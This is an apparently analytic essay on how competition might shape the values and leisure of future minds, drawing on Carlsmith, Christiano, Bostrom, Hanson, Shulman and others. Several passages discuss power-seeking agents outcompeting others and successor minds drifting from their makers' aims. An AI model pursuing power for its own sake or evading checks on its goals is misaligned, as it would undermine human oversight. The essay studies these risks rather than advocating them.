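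Carlsmith argues that even if we never build a power-maximiser, less extreme agents may come under pressure to become more like one. An agent that values power slightly for its own sake will accumulate it a little more readily than one that has to keep reminding itself what the power is for. Strategy-stealing could make this worse, because an agent that copies a power-maximiser's strategy has to postpone enjoyment. Some people who save for retirement for decades find they can no longer bring themselves to spend, and a mind that postponed enjoyment for a thousand years would have far longer to form the habit.

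He also admits that the example is somewhat rigged, because he can pick from every possible set of values the one best suited to beating ours. Real processes produce only some of those sets, and may never produce a pure power-maximiser that is also clever enough to win. An audience member made the related point that the failures of strategy-stealing could handicap bad agents as easily as good ones. I doubt anyone can settle this in general, because the answer depends on which rivals actually exist.

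A world of power-maximisers would not necessarily be as empty as the word "locust" suggests. The power-maximisers would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit each other, so they would be highly intelligent and keep learning. Their strategies might keep changing, so the world could be quite varied. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings, they would be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and he notes that creatures who cooperate because it is useful are not reliably kind to the weak. He still thinks it plausible that such a world would be terrible, and plausible enough that we should not simply let it happen.

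### Lasting costs and one-time costs

Carlsmith lists several other aims and habits that might put an agent at a disadvantage, and the growth rule helps show which matter most. A group that suffers a one-time loss but then grows as fast as its rivals keeps its reduced share indefinitely. If a disadvantage slows the group's growth every year, even slightly, the group will eventually lose almost all of its share.

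Protecting fragile beings may remain expensive even as a group grows richer. Suppose that keeping all present humans safe and comfortable takes 1% of a group's resources today and the same absolute amount each year from then on. If the group's wealth grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously, that share will fall to about one part in 15,000 within half a century, and supporting unchanged humans would hardly slow the group down. War could keep the cost high, because humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an enemy that needs none of these can attack them or hold them hostage. The group might have to keep spending a large part of its wealth on defending them, or give in to threats that would not work on its rival.

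Moral constraints look more like a lasting disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or break promises will keep having to turn down opportunities. But others will be more willing to trade with an agent they can trust, and some of the opportunities it turns down would have led to retaliation. Whether honesty raises or lowers growth overall probably depends on how easily agents can find out about each other's past behaviour. The problem is harder when the winning strategy itself involves suffering or tyranny, because a group that copied it would be producing what it wanted to prevent. Carlsmith considers the success of liberal societies over the past century to be weak evidence for optimism, since a century is short and humans have tried only a few of the possible political arrangements.

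Values that are harder to spread also face a lasting disadvantage. If some values spread more easily than others, their holders will gain converts year after year without growing any faster themselves. A group can protect its members by keeping them away from persuasive outsiders, but this will also cut them off from useful ideas.

Incaution is the strangest item on the list because selection can favor it even when it is a bad policy for each agent. Imagine a reckless strategy that, in each round, has a 90% chance of doubling an agent's resources and a 10% chance of destroying the agent. A single reckless agent has about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 rounds. But if 1,000 agents take these risks independently, about five will survive, each having doubled its resources 50 times. If there are enough resources for this growth, they will be far ahead of a careful agent that grew by half every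 round without risking destruction. An observer who met only the survivors might conclude that recklessness was wise. But if reckless agents could also destroy everyone around them, there might be no one left to observe the result.

### Will values and competition decouple?

Participants in online forums debate Carlsmith's remaining item, indifference to changes in one's own values, by asking whether values and competition will eventually "decouple". This would happen if an agent's aims no longer affected how well it competed, and agents could pass those aims on unchanged. The mixture of values at that point would then last, however fierce the competition became. Without decoupling, selection will keep changing what the surviving agents want.

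Strategy-stealing is the main argument for decoupling. The main argument against it is that a saver has to trust whoever eventually does the spending. Over a thousand years, the saver will redesign itself many times or build a series of successors, and it has to make sure each new version or successor still wants what the original wanted. An agent that is happy to be succeeded by anything powerful doesn't have to check. Several empires founded colonies that later broke away but still spread the founders' languages and laws much further than obedient colonies might have.

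There is also pressure towards faithful copying, because an agent that is careless about its successors will have successors that do not much resemble it and may not share its carelessness. Some people therefore expect selection to favour moderately faithful copying. Even that would prevent complete decoupling, because imperfect copying keeps producing new values for selection to act on.

Bostrom pointed out in 2004 that accurate copying would not be enough to preserve a mind's aims. Engineers can use error-correcting codes and repeated checks to reduce copying mistakes to almost nothing, but minds also change by learning, acquiring new faculties and hearing new ideas, and it is much harder to predict how those changes will affect their aims. If some eudaemonic agents turn into pure competitors, the eudaemonic population will decline unless at least as many turn back. If one in 1,000 converts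 in each generation and none convert back, the eudaemonic share of the population will halve in about 693 generations, even if both types grow equally fast. That would take more than 15,000 years for humans, but less than two years for minds that replace themselves with new versions every day.

He suggests a safeguard that only software could use. Before changing itself, an upload makes a copy and gives it the power to reverse the change within a set time. If the copy thinks the changed upload has become something the original would have rejected, it restores the earlier version. This could work well for small changes but less well for large ones, because the copy might not understand the changed mind, which might also be clever enough to persuade the copy not to reverse the change.

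Such checks take time and computing power, and their effect on selection depends heavily on whether agents must keep spending resources on them. Suppose careful agents spend 1% of their return on checking their successors, while careless ones spend nothing. If the return is 10%, the careful agents grow at 9.9%, and if they start with 99% of all resources, their share will fall to half in about 4,600 years. If they instead spend 1% of their wealth once to develop a reliable method that takes almost no resources to use afterwards, they lose only that 1%.

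Those who expect decoupling think the second picture is closer to the truth. An AI better than any human at designing AI would have to work out how to pass on its aims only once or a few times, because later generations would be cleverer and would inherit the theory. A civilisation using the energy of whole stars could check everything ten times with a tiny fraction of that energy, and it would lose far more if a successor turned on it. Others reply that the problem gets harder as the minds become more capable. A superintelligence might easily verify the aims of a mind like ours, but it has to verify those of another superintelligence, perhaps one with an untried design. The numbers that make up a neural network are not labelled to show which of them encode its goals, and the network may understand them no better than its makers do.

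The order of events also matters. A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* noted that Christiano was assuming that people would build far-sighted planners with stable values before much more evolution took place, that they would succeed in giving these planners good values, and that the planners could compete with other kinds of rivals. The commenter worried that stable planners might be too inefficient to survive competition with messier designs that were easier to build. Christiano replied that he expected people to get through the transition, but that by "expected" he meant a probability above 50%, not 90%. Even if verification eventually becomes easy, fast minds could first go through a very long period of selection, and the values that became permanent would be the ones that had survived it.

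I think the pessimists are right about the early period and the optimists have the better case about the distant future, though both judgments depend on guesses about how minds much cleverer than ours could check each other. But stable values would not be enough to make strategy-stealing work, because the savers also need a time when they can safely start spending. If the spenders in the table reinvest everything for 500 years, they keep their 99% for that time. If they then begin to use a fifth of their return while the reinvestors carry on as before, and nothing else has changed, their share starts to fall in year 500 and reaches half in year 730. They have delayed the decline by 500 years, but only by spending nothing on enjoyment during that time.

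The delay helps them only if conditions have changed by the time they start spending. If returns have fallen from 10% to 0.1% because there is little left to discover or claim, the spenders will take about 23,000 years to fall to half. If defending resources has also become much easier than seizing them, they can spend all their income and lose nothing. But if a rival can still take the property of anyone who stops arming, they will have to keep postponing their spending.

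## Whether competition would end leisure

Christiano's savers deliberately give up leisure now in the hope of enjoying it later. Leisure could also disappear without anyone planning it. If minds copy themselves faster than the economy grows, income per mind will fall towards subsistence, just covering the cost of staying alive or switched on, and few will be able to afford time off. If rewards go to whoever ranks highest, even minds with plenty to live on may work every hour they can, because anyone who rests falls behind. Limits on copying could prevent the poverty but would not stop the competition for rank.

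### Copying faster than the economy grows

Average income is total output divided by population. If an economy doubles every year, far faster than economies grow today, but its population of minds doubles every six months, income per mind halves every year. Minds that start with a thousand times the income they need will reach subsistence in about ten years.

Faster growth can't solve this for long, because the minds need energy. Ten billion minds that double in number every year will number about 10^40 after a century. Even light travels only 100 light-years in that time, and fewer than 20,000 stars lie within that distance of the Sun. If all of them were as bright as the Sun (most are much dimmer) and the minds captured all their light, each mind would have less than a billionth of a watt, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

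More efficient hardware would extend this growth only briefly. At 20 watts per mind, the population would need the whole output of those 20,000 stars after 65 years, long before anyone could have reached most of them. Minds that ran on a millionth of the power could keep doubling for only another 20 years.

So the doubling has to stop, but it could stop before everyone is poor. A population that levelled off at a trillion minds and shared only the Sun's light would have nearly 400 trillion watts per mind, roughly twenty times what all of humanity uses today. Either outcome is physically possible, so the argument for poverty also needs a reason to think that someone will always want to make another copy, however low incomes have fallen.

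### Hanson's upload economy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, traces that reason to the labour market. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more of her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she will agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it would if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. Even a copy that began in debt for its own brain and body might find life worth living if its wages left enough after repayments.

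She therefore agrees to be copied, and keeps agreeing until the wages of contract lawyers have fallen to the lowest she would accept. Lawyers who won't work for that little lose their jobs, even though there are now more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of her.

Very few uploads need to volunteer, because their copies can fill the market. There only have to be enough of them that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. Hanson expects lenders to speed this up by looking for capable people who will work for very little, since they are the most likely to repay. The population would soon consist mainly of minds who value life even when it is hard, and wages could then fall from what most people would accept to what a mind needs to survive.

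Hanson expects uploads to give up only the "frills" that don't add enough productivity to justify the resources they use, so some leisure could remain. He counts leisure among a lineage's possible investments, along with skills and new copies. In the long run, selection favours whichever investments earn the highest return. An upload who copies herself wildly because she likes the company will have many copies at first, but her lineage will lose out to others that invest more carefully.

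In *The Age of Em*, published 22 years later, Hanson estimates that most uploads would work hard for half or more of their waking hours and barely be able to afford to exist. For someone awake 16 hours a day, half is 56 hours a week, which is hard by present standards but leaves a good deal of time for other things. Uploads would have to pay for hardware, energy, cooling and space, but pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little, so even the poorest would live without hunger, cold or severe pain. Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, able and focused people who love their jobs.

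However, short-lived copies make the working week a misleading measure. Hanson expects uploads to split off copies, which he calls spurs, for tasks lasting several hours. A spur would then end or retire to a far slower speed. He thinks most uploads would see ending a spur as a choice about whether to remember an afternoon. He also expects that most uploads at any moment would be spurs.

Hanson observes that most uploads would remember plenty of recent leisure even if they were working hard most of the time. Suppose an upload takes a ten-hour day off and then makes 1,000 copies, each of which works for eight hours and then ends. Every copy remembers a recent day off, but only ten of the 8,010 hours they and the original lived through were leisure, or about one in 800.

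He also thinks most uploads would find it good to be an upload. He may well be right, and their satisfaction could be genuine. But lenders and employers would have chosen them for their willingness to live this way, so we could learn little from their approval about how the same life would suit anyone else.

This assumes that uploads arrive before AIs that can do the same work, which now seems unlikely, but the copying argument doesn't depend on that order. The owner of a capable AI can run more copies until the price of their labour falls to the cost of running them, whether or not the AI wants to exist. An upload who competes with those copies for work faces the same low wages. The AIs themselves lose leisure only if they could have enjoyed it.

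### The dream time

Hanson calls the wealth of the past two centuries a "dream time", a short exception in the history of life. Nearly all animals have lived close to subsistence, as did nearly all humans until about 200 years ago. Wealth now lets people hold mistaken beliefs and follow customs that do not help them survive, with little harm to themselves.

Hanson expects this to end because growth has to end. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10^86 times larger, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. Once there is little left to invent, population can catch up with output, and selection will favour behaviour that leaves the most successors. He allows an exception if governments control reproduction everywhere, but he doubts that people could coordinate well enough to do it soon.

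He has since criticised his own account in *Dreamtime Drift*, written shortly before the fifteenth anniversary of his essay on the subject. He says he let the issue of delusions distract him, and did not think enough about how culture would change during the dream time itself or how painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. He was still discussing the idea in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025).

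The argument that economic growth must end is much stronger than the argument that poverty will follow. If the population stopped growing when the economy did, people would stay as rich as they were. Incomes would fall only if the population kept growing, which depends on whether a desire for descendants spreads faster than anything that restrains it.

A low income does not necessarily mean long hours either. In Hanson's own account of human history, foragers lived near subsistence but had more leisure than the farmers who displaced them, although the farmers had more material comforts. His 1994 article suggests that foragers had some of this leisure because the season limits how much they can gain by working. Once they have gathered the ripe fruit, there is little point in looking for more. An upload would be in a worse position because, as long as it can find paid work, an extra hour of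 work buys more computing time in any season.

### Working to keep one's place

People also overwork when they are in no danger of poverty. In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described a "rat race" in which able people work too hard so that employers will not mistake them for less able ones. Suppose that an able worker is worth £300 a week more to a firm than a less able one, but managers can observe only hours. Both kinds of worker would prefer a 40-hour week. Each hour beyond 40 leaves an able worker £15 worse off and a less able worker £25 worse off, once the extra pay is weighed against tiredness and lost time.

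The firm can sort them by offering a £300 bonus to anyone who works 52 hours. The extra 12 hours cost an able worker £180, so she accepts and is £120 better off. They cost a less able worker £300, which cancels out the bonus, so he stays at 40. More than half of the able worker's bonus only makes up for the extra hours she works to prove that she is able.

If half the workers are able, a 40-hour week with an average bonus of £150 for everybody would suit both kinds of worker better. But a rival firm could then offer £250 for 45 hours. Allowing for the extra hours, this would be worth £175 to an able worker, so she would move. It would be worth only £125 to a less able worker, so he would stay. The rival would make £50 a week on each able worker, while the first firm could no longer afford its £150 bonus. Competition would bring back the long hours even though nearly everyone would prefer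 an agreement to avoid them.

In *Rat Race Redux*, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) looked for this pattern in large law firms. Partners share income, so each partner gains from having hard-working colleagues. They cannot directly observe how hard an associate (a lawyer who is not yet a partner) is inclined to work, so they use the hours the associate bills to clients when they decide on promotions. An associate who would like a shorter week therefore has a reason to hide that preference.

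In *Rat Race Redux*, data that the three economists collected at two large firms support their conclusion that associates work too many hours. They also found that many associates would trade future income for free time, especially if other associates did the same. That condition matters because someone who fears falling behind her colleagues has reason to care how long they work, while someone who works long hours simply because she wants the money has little reason to.

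Two firms are a small sample, but other evidence points the same way. In the 1990 US census, young lawyers in large cities worked about two hours a week more than young lawyers in smaller ones, while middle-aged lawyers worked about the same hours in both. This is consistent with young lawyers working longer to compete for promotion where they have many rivals. Big cities may also attract harder workers or make their work more productive, but these explanations don't as easily account for why the gap appears among young lawyers and not middle-aged ones.

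Lawyers may be unusual. In an online survey that ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* itself calls unscientific, 84.2% of responding associates said they would accept lower pay for a lower billable-hour requirement, and 31.9% wanted to work a fifth less. Unhappy associates had more reason to respond. In a May 1985 government survey of American workers in general, by contrast, only 8% wanted to work less and earn less at the same hourly rate (Shank 1986). A quarter wanted to work and earn more, and most of the rest were content. So the rat race seems to be strong in some professions rather than a general feature of paid work.

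Future people could compete on ability as well as hours worked. A lawyer cannot bill for more than 168 hours a week, but nobody knows of a similar limit on how far a mind could improve its memory or speed. A standard model of contests illustrates how much rivals might spend. In it, *N* equally able rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each does best to spend *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*² when the others do the same. Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, ten spend 90% and a hundred spend 99%. If they all spent a tenth as much, each would have the same chance of winning and keep far more, but any one of them could then gain by spending a little more.

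The model exaggerates the waste from self-improvement because, in the model, effort produces nothing except a better chance of winning. If surgeons compete by acquiring steadier hands, their patients benefit even if the ranking of surgeons never changes. But the surgeons lose the option of staying as they were. A surgeon who declines this year's improvement falls behind, and after everyone else has had it for a decade, she may not find work.

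How harmful this competition is depends on what happens to the losers. Someone with a secure income can stop competing and lose only the prize. In an economy of minds on subsistence wages, a worker who falls slightly behind can't pay for the hardware it runs on, so to stop competing is to be switched off. Competition and subsistence wages therefore make each other much more dangerous.

### What has happened to working hours

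The history of the industrial countries is the obvious evidence against both fears. According to the Boston Fed's *Beating the Clock* (1999), the average American manufacturing worker in the 1880s worked ten hours a day, six days a week, with four holidays a year. As productivity and incomes rose, the working week became so much shorter that in 1964 Life magazine announced an Age of Leisure. Firms and workers both faced plenty of competition throughout this period.

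Working hours in rich countries have fallen little since the early 1980s, and have sometimes risen, though Keynes had expected them to be much shorter by now. In *Getting Out of the Rat Race*, Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck (2022) ask why, and why hours differ so much between rich countries. These countries have similar technology and compete in the same world markets, so the differences suggest that institutions and customs matter a good deal.

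Working hours fell while incomes were rising, but the subsistence argument is about a time when incomes fall. If the same relationship held in reverse, hours would get longer. The history is therefore better evidence against an unstoppable race for rank than against the predicted effects of copying.

A simple economic model in a footnote to Hanson's 1994 article helps separate the effects of wages on leisure from those of wealth. It assumes that people's satisfaction is the product of powers of leisure and consumption. If someone has *T* waking hours, earns a wage *w* and receives an unearned income *k*, the best amount of leisure is *s*(*T* + *k*/*w*), where *s* is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much the person values leisure. A person with no unearned income therefore takes the same amount of leisure at any wage. Hanson thought this could explain why leisure had changed little over the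 centuries. His premise fits poorly with the fall from the 60-hour week, and he later wrote in *The Age of Em* that leisure had risen steadily in the industrial era.

The model is more useful when people have unearned income. Someone with 16 waking hours who cares equally about leisure and consumption (*s* is one half) takes eight hours of leisure if she lives on wages alone. If she also receives investment income worth eight hours' wages, she takes 12. If her wage then halves while her investment income stays the same, she stops working. Falling wages can therefore increase leisure among people who own enough capital. Hanson expects those who had invested in the upload economy to be able to stop working and still get richer.

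Some uploads could join them. He expects the upload economy to double about every month. If savings grew as fast, a mind could live on the interest from savings worth about 1.4 months of its running costs. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience those 1.4 months as 120 years, and nobody on a subsistence wage could save so much. But running costs are proportional to speed, so the same upload could slow to human speed and retire on savings equal to its former running costs for about six weeks of experienced time. It would then experience a thousandth as much in each calendar year, and would need far larger savings once growth slowed.

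Owners keep their leisure only if they do not divide their capital among too many copies. An upload who makes nine copies and shares everything equally leaves each of the ten with a tenth of the original fortune. A small group that owned enough and limited its own copying could live at ease among billions of poor workers, however many copies the workers made. Its share of total wealth would shrink, though, and it would depend on others to respect its property. Keeping average income high is much harder, because everyone has to limit copying. Hanson notes that a family of copies might agree to stay small to keep its wages up, but the agreement would not bind other families. He expects national bans only to delay uploading, since another country would eventually allow it, and points out that people might make copies in secret.

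Rest might also survive because it can raise output. Naked Capitalism (2018) quotes the writer Tom Walker, who says that output per worker rose after the British parliament passed a ten-hours law in 1848, and again when employers experimented with the eight-hour day in the 1890s. Better machines and management could account for part of these increases, so the examples don't show how much came from shorter hours. But tired people plausibly work badly, which would give even an employer who cares only about output a reason to send them home.

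This reason is weaker if workers are software. A firm could save a copy of a worker just after a good holiday and start every new task from that copy, so it would get as many rested workers as it liked and pay for only one holiday. Play may also help people discover things, and that benefit would be harder to reproduce from a saved copy, because copies that start out identical may tend to have the same ideas. But a lineage that played in order to make discoveries would play only as much as those discoveries justified.

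### Whether play would survive as display

In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, conscious workers work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He argues that art, sport and friendship were useful to our ancestors but are not guaranteed to remain so.

It is not obvious why leisure activities such as dancing were useful in the first place. Modern conditions can explain why people have few children, but they can't explain dancing, which people already did in the Pleistocene. One explanation is that such displays are costly signals. A peacock's enormous tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so a peahen who prefers large tails will tend to choose healthy mates. Wit, grace and generosity may similarly be hard to fake without the brains, health or wealth behind them. If future minds also need to judge each other, play might survive because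 it wins them mates, allies or jobs.

Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and a mind that reproduces by copying itself does not need a mate. There may also be easier ways to prove one's qualities. A bank already prefers account statements to an expensive watch as proof of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its intelligence or loyalty without needing a display such as a poem. Even if such displays survived, they might not be worth having. Bostrom says future signals could resemble the song of the nightingale or the croak of the toad. Some human displays have been destructive. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

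The point about auditing is the most doubtful. People could already exchange certificates of their income and health on a first date, but hardly anyone does, and doing so would show a lack of tact. When the quality in question is charm or taste, the audience wants the display itself as well as evidence of the quality. For example, a certificate that a comedian is funny can't replace the jokes. This gives play some protection as long as there are minds that enjoy it and can pay for it, but none if selection has removed the audience as well.

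Hanson's uploads fall somewhere in between. He expects them to put less effort into showing off than we do, but still to display their abilities and loyalty to their teams, and to enjoy intense entertainment when not working. They would still fall in love, although sex would be only for recreation. They would keep these habits largely because they are copies of humans that nobody yet knows how to redesign.

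### Whether a life of ease needs rivals

Some philosophers worry instead about too much leisure. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a "plastic" world where technology is so advanced that people can have almost anything they want at once. With nothing difficult and important left to do, they might become like spoiled, bored children. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that such a world probably wouldn't last.

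His argument begins with an AI that can replicate itself and keep its descendants to a stable design. If they multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially, and once there are several such lineages, they will compete. Minds with no interest in reproducing will have to compete too, because they need some of the same resources. A superintelligence might be able to turn a mountain into candy, for example, but ten thousand others would want to use the mountain for something else. Even if our descendants could use 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at nearly the speed of light, the amount would be finite, and those near the crowded centre would run short first.

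Technology also cannot give everyone first place in a contest, or give each person control over all the others, so minds with rivals would always have something to strive for. Bostrom mentions these limits, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underrates them.

Schwitzgebel does not expect the competition to be especially hostile. Evolution often rewards cooperation, and he suggests that sexual selection might favour great artistic taste or benevolence. This is more hopeful than Bostrom's expectation that advanced minds may not reproduce sexually at all. Schwitzgebel grants that some futures would have no reproductive competition, but he guesses that they would be unstable, because a single lineage that began to multiply would restart it. His guess assumes that nobody could stop the lineage while it was small.

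If he is right, competition would cure boredom, but in very different ways. A team of rivals building something vast and beautiful would have a purpose, and so would a worker who has to make a tiny improvement by the end of the day to pay for tomorrow's electricity. People in a plastic utopia could also set themselves difficult tasks, as mountaineers do now. Some would find these tasks pointless because their survival wouldn't depend on them, but they would be free to stop.

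## Pressures toward a single design of mind

Competition for work would also affect which minds exist. An employer who can copy any worker has little reason to hire the second best, and uploads have little reason to maintain skills they can rent. These choices could reduce the number of kinds of mind even if nobody making them wants that.

### Copying the best worker

The best tax lawyer in a city can serve only so many clients, so the tenth best and the hundredth best make a living too. Copying would remove that limit, since one well-trained upload could become a billion lawyers, as Hanson told Gizmodo. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes a hypothetical worker who is a tenth of one percent more effective than the runner-up and accepts any number of copies. Every employer might choose him, so a difference that hardly anyone would notice today could give him millions of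 times as many successors.

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He has variously estimated that most uploads would come from a few hundred to about a thousand clans. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he compares clans to brands, citing a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods sold in the United States. In 83% of the 48 product categories with a statistically clear pattern, a few big firms held most of the market, though none held more than 75%. Members of a clan could share a reputation, as a brand's products do, so he expects a few clans to dominate each occupation. He also suggests that people might prefer to deal with types they have known all their lives, as foragers did, which would favour the few hundred types that most people know well. Even so, he thinks probably no clan would make up more than a third of the population.

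A few hundred clans of unequal size contain less variety than the same number of equal size. If there were 300, with the second-largest half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size, and so on, the largest would have about 16% of the population and the effective number of clans would be about 24. *Variations*, a later chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts that the top clans would slowly increase their share as capital drifted between clans and employers learned which clans were best at which jobs.

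Price competition gives the runners-up some protection. An advantage of 0.1% is worth only about 0.1% of a worker's wage, so if the leading clan demanded 1% more, employers would switch to the next best, and would therefore have a reason to keep it in storage. Unlike an extinct species, a stored mind can run again whenever someone pays for the hardware. Copying could make most kinds of mind very rare without destroying them, although their knowledge would go out of date in storage.

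According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks the chosen originals would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needed. A critic at Econlib (2016) asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. This is a good objection, because people chosen for the same temperament are much more alike than people chosen at random. Hanson's description of uploads in the book's *Introduction* partly supports it. He expects them to be more conscientious, agreeable, patient and work-oriented than we are, and less neurotic, but also to have more vivid personalities.

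### Buying in the parts of a mind

Hanson's employers choose between whole minds. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", another scenario from Bostrom's 2004 essay, separate modules are also for sale, the parts from which he imagined building joined minds. Modules may need training before they can work together, and those that follow a common standard can work with the most other modules. This makes them more productive, so most of the economy comes to use standard modules, though some specialist work still needs unusual ones.

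An upload can then outsource her mental functions through a series of easy decisions. She stops maintaining her own arithmetic ability because she can rent a better module whenever she does her accounts. Next she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words. Eventually she lets an executive module read her goals and manage her life, since it makes better decisions than she does. Bostrom compares uploads who keep these functions to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. Such uploads may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and over time lose to those who outsource.

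An upload could outsource her mind one function at a time without any single step seeming to end it. Suppose she has 20 functions, and outsourcing each one cuts her running costs by 1%. Once she has outsourced them all, an upload who had kept everything would be paying about 22% more than she does, which nobody on a subsistence wage could afford. But little would remain of her except a set of goals and a bank account, and thousands of others would use the same modules. If consciousness requires one system that brings perception, memory and choice together, she may no longer be conscious. An economy of such uploads could still be full of intelligent activity, and even new inventions, with no one to enjoy them.

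All this assumes that a human-like bundle of abilities is not the most efficient unit. Bostrom grants that it might be. If an arithmetic module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit a particular executive module, a complete mind could outperform a collection of modules bought separately. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, because our kind of mind may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Our ancestors also had to have every ability in their own brains, since they could not rent abilities from others.

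The difficulty of fitting parts together probably varies a great deal between functions. Arithmetic is easy to outsource because the questions and answers are short. An example from Sotala and Valpola suggests why other kinds of thinking are harder to outsource. An economist may fail to see that a problem in her field resembles one in physics unless she knows a lot of physics herself. She could hire a physicist, but she would have to know that there was something to ask. Minds might therefore outsource arithmetic but continue to rely on their own judgement.

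Minds built from standard parts can still differ from one another. If a mind has 20 functions and can use a module from any of five suppliers for each, the 100 modules allow about 95 trillion combinations. Standardisation reduces the variety of parts and of the ways they connect, but the variety of complete minds could still increase, if complete minds are still worth assembling.

### Copies that accept deletion

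A group of copies could also compete as a unit. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive. Such a group could use a new, rested copy for each short task and delete that copy afterward. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

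He thinks experiments would matter more. The group could teach a million copies in a million ways, use the best learners as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the brain software in the same way. Most changes would leave the copy confused or mentally ill, but a few might help. Rivals could borrow the successful methods if they worked on any brain, but if they worked only on the brain the group had experimented on, the group's lead would grow with every round.

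The method depends on minds that accept deletion, and Shulman argues that some people's existing beliefs would lead them to accept it. Some would see deletion as a small loss of memory, which is how Hanson expects uploads to see the end of a spur. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. A soldier who would die for her country might be willing to die for it a hundred million times, so long as other copies carried on with her life. An upload who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about each other, because she cares about them all.

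Superorganisms would have several competitive advantages. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets a group outbid its rivals for computers. A firm that has bred a better worker normally needs the courts to stop others from copying that worker, but members of a superorganism would choose not to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Replacing copies with fresh ones after a short period would also keep their loyalties from drifting.

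Shulman's most extreme example is a war in which the side that strikes first destroys the other but loses 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Self-concerned people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would regard the loss as ordinary deletion and replacement, and could recover its numbers in under four months if it doubled its hardware every month. He applied the argument to intelligent software in general, including AI, in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar at Oxford that January.

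Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that most of these gains do not require shared values. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, yet property, contracts and trade kept farming going. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, and extending those rights to dealings between copies would take little extra effort. He also thinks evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

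His objection about specialisation bears most directly on the number of designs. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to combine in one mind. A group that keeps reverting to a single saved version therefore loses much of its ability to innovate. The version that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than the best mind for that job. Suppose a firm has three kinds of task, and a generalist scores 90 on each while three specialists each score 100 on their own. The firm does better with the specialists unless mistrust and misunderstanding between them waste a tenth or more of their output.

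Hanson accepts that workers in the same line of work may all be copies of one intensively trained upload, and that this would make coordination somewhat easier. He doubts that this advantage would extend much further. Loyalty and shared values are usually stronger within a team than within a nation, and within one brain than within a family. Shulman gives good reasons to expect uniform groups larger than any human firm could manage, but his argument for one group taking over everything depends on fast growth or war as well as the advantages of copying.

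### Joining minds and joining firms

Copies of one upload start with the same aims, and unrelated minds could acquire common aims by merging, which Sotala and Valpola call coalescence. In a human brain, 200 to 250 million fibres connect the two halves, and cutting them can leave a person with what seem to be two separate streams of attention. Coalescence would do the reverse, but joining two living brains would probably take at least millions of connections. A 2006 implant that Sotala and Valpola cite had 96 electrodes, and newer implants have around a thousand. Merging uploads would be easier, since a connection between neurons in two emulated brains might not differ much from one within a single brain. The two brains might still need months or years to learn to interpret each other's signals.

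Coalescence, the merging of minds, would remove a risk of betrayal that contracts only reduce. Sotala and Valpola imagine a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests joining one devoted to Sweden's. The combined mind would want to serve both countries, so neither side could later betray the deal. Minds that don't care about keeping a separate identity could accept more of these mergers than minds that do, so they might come to dominate. Eventually, the surviving minds could share almost all their memories and differ only in their ultimate aims. Their knowledge, and perhaps their form, would have converged while their values remained varied.

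Minds would have plenty of reasons to refuse to coalesce. The merged mind might not be sane, and it would know all its members' secrets. Two communist minds could join and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Someone who wants to remain herself could stay out and send a copy to join instead. Coalescence would then add a mind and remove none, and it would reduce variety only if the minds that stayed out couldn't compete.

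Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AIs could get many of these benefits without joining. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. People pursue their own interests, hide information and have to watch each other, and at some size these costs cancel the gains. If every worker were a copy of an AI that does what the chief executive wants, nearly all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear.

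Part of the gain would come from mergers between monopolies. Suppose one monopoly makes engines at no cost, another puts them in cars and pays only for the engines, and 100 buyers value a car at amounts ranging evenly from nothing to £100,000. If each firm sets the price that maximizes its own profit, an engine costs £50,000 and a car £75,000, and 25 people buy one. A single owner would sell 50 cars at £50,000 each and make a third more profit than the two firms combined. Human firms can merge for the same reason, but then someone has to manage the larger company. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run an entire economy.

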